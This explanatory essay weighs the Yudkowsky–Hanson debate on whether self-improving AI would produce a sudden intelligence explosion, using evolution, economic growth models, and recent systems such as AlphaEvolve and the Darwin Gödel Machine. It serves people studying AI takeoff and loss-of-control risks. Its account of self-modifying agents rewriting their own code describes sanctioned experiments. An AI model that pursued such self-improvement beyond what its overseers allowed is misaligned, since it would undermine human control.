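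These replies answer Hanson's evidence, but they also remove most of the support that history could give the first claim. If object-level changes produced most of the big events, the historical record cannot show that a change at the root will produce a bigger one. In his own summary, Yudkowsky came closer to saying that, given what happened without recursion, people should imagine what would happen with it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second claim.

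### The path to the human brain

Yudkowsky treats natural selection as an optimizer of roughly constant power. If better brains had become ever harder to find, progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign of this in human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from the earlier *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Nor did evolution produce ape-like human ancestors a few million years after the first neurons and then take another 800 million years to produce people.

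Yudkowsky's other evidence is the human brain. In 2008 he wrote that it was three times as large as expected for a primate with a human's body, and that the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead involved in planning, was six times as large as expected. The human brain did not need a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power or a thousand times as many genes. He inferred that returns had not diminished, at least up to the human level, and had probably increased slightly.

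The dates only partly support Yudkowsky. The usual fossil estimates put the appearance of *Homo habilis* at roughly 2.4 million years ago, *Homo erectus* at 1.9 million and *Homo sapiens* at 0.3 million, so the second step took about three times as long as the first. That is well short of ten times as long, but progress was steady or accelerating only if the second step was at least about three times as large, and Yudkowsky offers no measure of that. The prefrontal figure is less certain than the whole-brain figure, because together they imply that the prefrontal region takes up twice the expected share of the brain, and anatomists disagree about whether it has grown disproportionately.

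Even with correct figures, the inference is incomplete, because returns compare inputs with outputs. Hanson told Yudkowsky that a brain four times the size of a chimpanzee's was "far from sufficient" to show that returns had not diminished. Brain size also seems to be the wrong input to measure. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, arguing that evolution would have produced humans much sooner if it had only needed to quadruple the size of an early ancestor's brain.

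Yudkowsky allowed that selection on the brain may have strengthened over the last few million years, either through mate choice or because brains came to matter more for survival and reproduction. If so, the input (selection pressure) was rising during the same period in which he saw the best evidence of good returns.

### Would anyone have seen evolution fail?

Goetz raised a different objection, that perhaps conditions favored intelligence for a while by luck, and humans see a rapid rise because only those who benefited from such luck exist to observe it. Michael Vassar, another reader, answered that such luck should be spread evenly over all of evolutionary history rather than speeding up only the last stretch.

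Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, imagine that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. Every civilization would still find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, so we may learn nothing from our existence alone about how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence.

Whether it does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room, and one of them finds that she is in room 7. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of whichever group exists. Her chance of being in room 7 would then be 1 in 10 after heads and 1 in 1,000 after tails, so she should give heads a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication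 assumption, her existence also favors the larger group by a hundred to one. This cancels the evidence from her room number, so she should think heads and tails equally likely.

Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. With the self-sampling assumption alone, Shulman and Bostrom have to look for facts that observers would not automatically find.

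Other animals became clever separately from humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Human observers necessarily have clever ancestors, but they could have existed in a world without clever octopuses or crows. In a set of slides, Shulman gives three possible explanations: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from crow or chimpanzee to human is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain unusually easy to build on.

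The timing of evolution helps to limit the second possibility. The model Shulman and Bostrom use treats a hard step as one that would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is proportional to $t^n$. Humans appeared after roughly four fifths of the Earth's habitable period. If there were seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish this early would be

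$$0.8^7\approx 0.21.$$

If there were many more hard steps, completing them this early would be very surprising. Hard steps also tend to be spread out over time on planets where all of them occur, so the model implies with high confidence that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor.

Vassar's reply therefore holds up fairly well. Luck could hide one great obstacle between apes and humans, but it could hardly have produced hundreds of small accelerations. This makes it more plausible that engineers can build human-level intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about returns, because a search can succeed reliably even if it keeps getting harder.

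### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, science or culture. A simple change might have made them much better at these things, but there was little selection pressure to produce it sooner. Traits that a process isn't selecting for can improve suddenly even when progress is gradual in the ones it is. Since people will build AI to be useful, he expected its usefulness to improve more smoothly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument" and also quotes his point that what evolution selects for changes over time.

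Natural selection may not favor greater intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that a better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature, and that animals likely to die young benefit less from learning. Human evolution could therefore have been slow even if better brains were easy to design, or have sped up because intelligence became more advantageous. In either case, we could not infer from its speed how returns change as brains improve.

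Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued over the essay. Yudkowsky agreed that the rise of general ability should look at least somewhat different when someone is deliberately aiming for it. But he noted that selection for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting rivals had produced brains that could design nuclear plants. He argued that since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, there must be small changes to a chimpanzee-like brain that open up many new abilities together. He thought Christiano started from an intuition that progress is smooth and then found reasons to set aside the one case that contradicts it.

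The argument from human evolution and Christiano's argument can both be right. The human case shows that some small changes have very wide effects, at least for brains like ours. Christiano's argument is about when people looking for such changes would find them. If they find the useful ones early, while their systems are still weak, they could arrive as a series of modest improvements. Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't settle the question of timing, because nobody was looking for such changes when chimpanzees evolved.

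### Brains or culture

It is also unclear how much of the human advantage comes from the brain. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope disputes the common argument that AI should leap ahead of its training process as humans leapt ahead of evolution. He attributes the human leap largely to culture, which let people keep what earlier generations had learned. AI developers can already preserve what a system has learned.

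A simple model shows how a small change in the brain could have this effect. Suppose each generation invents one new skill and passes on a fraction *r* of its skills. The total then levels off at $1/(1-r)$, the same sum as for the neutrons in Fermi's pile. A society that passes on 90 percent of its skills ends up with 10, and one that passes on 99 percent ends up with 100. A slightly better memory or a little more patience with children could therefore give a society ten times as many skills without anyone becoming ten times as good at inventing them.

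Artifacts improved suddenly a few tens of thousands of years ago with the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe. Yudkowsky cites this as a slight hint that intelligence has a critical threshold. But *Homo sapiens* is several times older than that, so the timing fits a slow build-up of culture at least as well as a threshold. He had also allowed that humans might have little more raw thinking power than chimpanzees, but use it in a few more areas and with more reflection.

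Yudkowsky also argued against crediting human achievements mostly to culture. He wrote that nobody would try to replace one human with four chimpanzees, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not like one scientist who has read and can connect all their papers. But the chimpanzee comparison doesn't show how much brains had to improve, because the human also has language and thousands of years of inherited knowledge.

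### Which abstractions to trust

These disagreements stemmed from Hanson's rule that new abstractions should first prove useful on familiar cases. A theory of how Einstein reached his insights, for example, should also explain ordinary insights, because there is so little evidence about geniuses. Yudkowsky answered that past data usually fits more than one abstraction, so passing such a test may prove little.

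Yudkowsky gave Moore's law as an example. Past growth in chip speed could be modeled as a function of time, of growing investment (perhaps with diminishing returns), or of the efforts of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three models fit the same history, but they give different forecasts if the researchers themselves start running on faster chips.

He found a similar problem in economics, in a theory that new ideas come from combining old ones. With *N* ideas taken three at a time, there are

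$$\frac{N!}{3!\,(N-3)!}$$

combinations, which is already 161,700 for a hundred ideas. The theory then uses only the conclusion that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Any other theory with that conclusion would fit equally well, so the data gives no support to the details about combining ideas.

Hanson replied that hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing the abstractions of growth theory with each other and with data, while Yudkowsky was asking people to trust his own untested abstractions. Yudkowsky then asked what would have happened to Moore's law if computers had been able to run human-level researchers in 1970. Hanson pointed to his own paper on economic growth with machine workers. Yudkowsky read it and objected that its machine workers became cheaper over time but never faster. He asked how many new assumptions someone could add to a model before Hanson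 would call it untested.

Hanson said that simple models use a single quantity for labor that covers the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky argued that these are not interchangeable. Someone with chips a hundred times as fast could run a hundred times as many researchers or run the same ones a hundred times as fast, and would choose whichever brought more progress, so the gain must be at least as large as from speed alone. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately.

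*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later compared Hanson's position to the outside view, which predicts from past outcomes instead of detailed plans. For example, people plan to finish their Christmas shopping too early, so the date they finished last year is a better guide. The paper compared Yudkowsky's position to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that an observed relationship can change when policy does. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the trade-off shifted.

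Lucas's argument is a good reason to doubt that present trends will continue after a change in who does the research, but it can't be used to predict the new trend. For that, Yudkowsky relied on his claim about brains. That claim concerns the past, so biologists could test it without waiting for a self-improving AI. Hanson asked whether any literature supported it, and said that if the result was new it seemed quite publishable, though journals would want more analysis. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether anyone had looked into it.

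## How the model fares against AI since 2008

On 3 December 2008, two days after restating the five levels, Yudkowsky wrote down which routes to advanced AI his analysis permitted and which it excluded. He permitted three:

1. Programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is duller than they are but much faster. Its *k* rises above 1, it improves itself to the level of a very smart human, it works out how intelligence operates, and then it explodes. Yudkowsky called this the major nightmare scenario.
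2. Programmers with the same partial understanding build a mind that does many tasks well but can't handle changing itself, let alone AI theory. They push it along fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability. It must already use a huge amount of hardware or gain little from more, since otherwise extra hardware alone could set off an explosion.
3. Programmers who understand intelligence deeply build a mind that changes itself only in ways it can prove correct or at least not catastrophic.

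Yudkowsky thought the researcher-driven route unlikely and wrote that it would count against him "to some degree". He also listed three things that should not happen:

- A self-modifying AI climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops.
- Researchers push an AI that barely modifies itself to human level and then somewhat past the smartest humans, and it still gains no insight into its own workings and doesn't explode.
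- Many specialized AIs trade knowledge and skills, and their whole economy speeds up together. Yudkowsky attributed this forecast to Hanson, but warned that he might have misunderstood him.

Yudkowsky rejected an economy of specialist AIs for two reasons. He thought human-like skill in one field depends on abilities that serve all the others, so an AI that could only do biology research would be like an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He also thought AIs with different designs would struggle to share what they had learned. In 2008 nobody could buy ready-made learned content to plug into a new AI program, so he expected each AI's improvements to stay and compound within it.

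The point about general ability has held up better. The strongest AIs today are general-purpose language models, and the same model can write code, prove theorems and discuss biology. But learned content is now easy to share, because some companies publish their trained models for anyone to build on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. That lead is short while progress is steady, but it would be enormous in a takeoff lasting weeks.

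### The levels inside a neural network

Yudkowsky's 2008 examples involve an AI built from parts that programmers wrote and could replace. A neural network instead computes with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers choose its structure, its training data and a measure of error. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly nudges the weights to reduce the error. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted.

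| Level | In a trained neural network |
|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Researchers, their training code and gradient descent |
| Cognitive | The algorithms that training has produced in the weights |
| Metaknowledge | Methods stored in the weights, plus written instructions and the program that gives the model its tools |
| Knowledge | Facts stored in the weights, plus notes and files the model reads as it works |
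| Object | The task, such as fixing a bug |

The top level now looks more like natural selection than Yudkowsky's example did, because gradient descent produces working circuits without anyone designing them. The boundary between cognition and knowledge has mostly disappeared because the same weights hold both. Training a model on new facts can therefore also change how it reasons. Metaknowledge is now split between written instructions, which a developer can change in seconds, and habits in the model's weights, which the developer can change only by retraining it.

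Yudkowsky's memory example is hard to apply to a network, which has no separate storage algorithm to swap out. He conceded that a system this tangled would probably stay inert. However, present models can help write the training code and data for their successors, which Ord also counts as recursive self-improvement. This is slower than a model editing itself because someone has to train the successor, and Chan and colleagues report that a leading company's training run can take three months or more.

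### Which loops have closed

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced that May, is an early example of a language model speeding up its own training. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and a database supplies good versions for further changes. The system found a better rule for dividing up matrices in a kernel, or low-level routine, that multiplies them while Gemini trains. This made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

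This closed only a small part of the loop, as the gap between those figures shows. A 23 percent speed-up reduces the kernel's own running time by about 19 percent. If that saved 1 percent overall, the kernel must have taken up about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than about 5 percent. Engelbart's word processor was limited in the same way, because it too sped up only a small part of the work.

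AlphaEvolve worked on the code that trains Gemini, so its object-level problem was part of Gemini's metacognitive level. Engineers still chose the problem and supplied the evaluator, and the learning method stayed the same. AlphaEvolve also rewrites some of its own prompts, which is a small change to its metaknowledge, and it did worse on matrix multiplication when the researchers turned this off. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and estimated that each cycle of the feedback loop takes months.

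The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites more of itself. It began as a language model inside a simple program that let it run commands and edit files. This coding agent examined its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own program. The system tested each new version and kept every one that could still edit code. It then chose which of these to modify next, favoring those that scored high and had produced few new versions.

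After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects, up from 20 percent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. When the original agent made all the modifications in a control experiment, the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that agents that became better at coding also became better at improving agents. Yudkowsky's optimizing compiler gained no such ability from a second pass over its own code.

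Most of the agent's changes were to its tools and metaknowledge, and would have been familiar to Engelbart. It gave itself a more precise editing tool, made several attempts at each problem and used another model to choose the best. The cognitive level, a frozen copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rules for choosing parent agents were both protected. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work because it takes so much computing power.

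With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved program solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19 percent for the original program with the same model. An improvement found with one model worked immediately with another, which is evidence against Yudkowsky's view that such improvements would stay local.

Later systems have made more of the search process open to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. EURISKO also had rules for changing its rules, so this ability alone doesn't guarantee continued progress.

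### Can AI choose the experiments?

To improve the cognitive level, an AI needs to know which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an AI chip, or 120 hours of real time. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, at least two on each, and the best human attempt set the standard.

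The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing power (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The growth of final scores has not sped up, and they still double about every 14.6 months. Both results can hold if scores flatten out as computing power increases, because a modest lead in score then becomes a large lead in efficiency. For example, if each doubling of computing power adds two points, a model that scores two points more than an expert can match the expert with half the computing power.

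TasteVal measures a skill that an AI would need to take over the metacognitive level, but it doesn't close a loop, since the problems, the coding agent and the model's weights all stay fixed. It also leaves out choosing which problem to work on, and models seem weaker at that. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models did well on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, the test would penalize a good idea that nobody had pursued.

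Judgment of this kind is hard to score because researchers often disagree. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' choices in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic estimated that human researchers would agree with those choices 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The companies have handed AI the execution of their work faster than its direction. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. AI completed a much smaller share of research and development with only high-level human supervision, though that share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

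### Returns to software research

Suppose AI took over all of this work. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this question in 2025, and both are also among Chan's co-authors. The usual model is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labor. A higher *β* means that ideas get harder to find faster, and *λ* describes how much extra labor helps. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *E* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if the ratio $r=\lambda/\beta$ is above 1.

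Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill estimated *r* in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90 percent interval extends below 1. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is closer to the threshold. All such estimates rest on rough data. Ho and Whitfill measured labor by counting authors of published papers, and computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress they credit to research may have come from better hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so the true value could be higher.

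With Ho and Whitfill's average values, *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and infinitely many doublings occur by month 19. The formula therefore predicts a long, visible acceleration followed by something like Yudkowsky's FOOM, although Chan and colleagues note that the formula breaks down in this limit, where physical constraints would take over.

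The value of *λ* is surprisingly high. Ord explains that it is normally at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Setting it to 1 while keeping the same *r* lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so the acceleration still happens but takes longer.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look at the loop as it is now, with humans still in it. They multiply three quantities:

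- A 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises the efficiency of AI algorithms by about 1 percent, since both have roughly tripled each year.
- A 1 percent increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
- Each extra point on the index raises research productivity by some fraction *x*.

The loop sustains its own acceleration if

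$$1\times 6.5\times x>1,$$

so *x* has to be above about 15 percent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. The product is then about 0.6. This plays the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*, and in these terms the pile is still below criticality.

The result depends heavily on the first figure. Another estimate they cite, which counts all stages of training, has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

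### Computing power as the bottleneck

These calculations may leave out the scarcest input, which is chips for running AI experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 was used for work other than final training runs. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least 2 million top human researchers. These AI researchers would all have to share the same chips for their experiments.

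Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in 2025. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. If small experiments can predict what will work at large scale, the bottleneck is much less severe. Researchers already make some such predictions, but nobody knows how far they can be extended.

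TasteVal is directly relevant to this question because an AI that chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as an expert gets as much from its chips as the expert would from 2.3 times as many. Better judgment could therefore partly replace hardware, if it improves faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Uneven abilities could also stop an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together, where AI can improve only one. If each uses half the compute, reducing one to zero only doubles overall efficiency. They call the result a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. AlphaEvolve fits this description because it needs an automatic evaluator, such as a timer that measures how fast a kernel runs.

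### Two readings of the record

AI has mostly followed the researcher-driven route that Yudkowsky thought unlikely. Programmers with partial insight built systems that use enormous amounts of hardware, and improved them past average human ability at many tasks. Chan and colleagues describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady. The length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Companies also spent far more on chips and staff, so this acceleration may not have come from AI improving itself.

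Christiano expected something like this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that AI would gradually get better at improving itself, mostly by doing research as humans do, and that being smart enough to improve itself was not a crucial threshold. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), Hanson still thought it unlikely that one AI would suddenly outgrow its owners and rivals.

The other reading is that the decisive feedback loop, in which AI improves AI, has not yet closed. Yudkowsky expected the sharpest break only when an AI could do AI theory as researchers do, and AI still needs substantial human help to complete most research. On this view, the past eighteen years tested only the part of the theory in which researchers drive AI progress, and a *k* of 0.6 is as poor a guide to what happens above 1 as Fermi's pile was at its fifty-sixth layer.

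Yudkowsky came to rely less on recursion. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he pointed to AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. This supports his claim that human ability is not a natural stopping point. But AlphaZero's learning algorithm stayed fixed throughout, which shows that an AI can pass that point quickly with its metacognitive level protected. A fast rise would therefore not by itself confirm the argument from the five levels.

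The one clear numerical test between Yudkowsky and Christiano slightly favored Yudkowsky. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave it about 8 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. On this evidence, someone who had trusted both men equally should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one. But the forecast was about how fast AI's mathematical ability would improve, and human researchers were still running the process that improved it.
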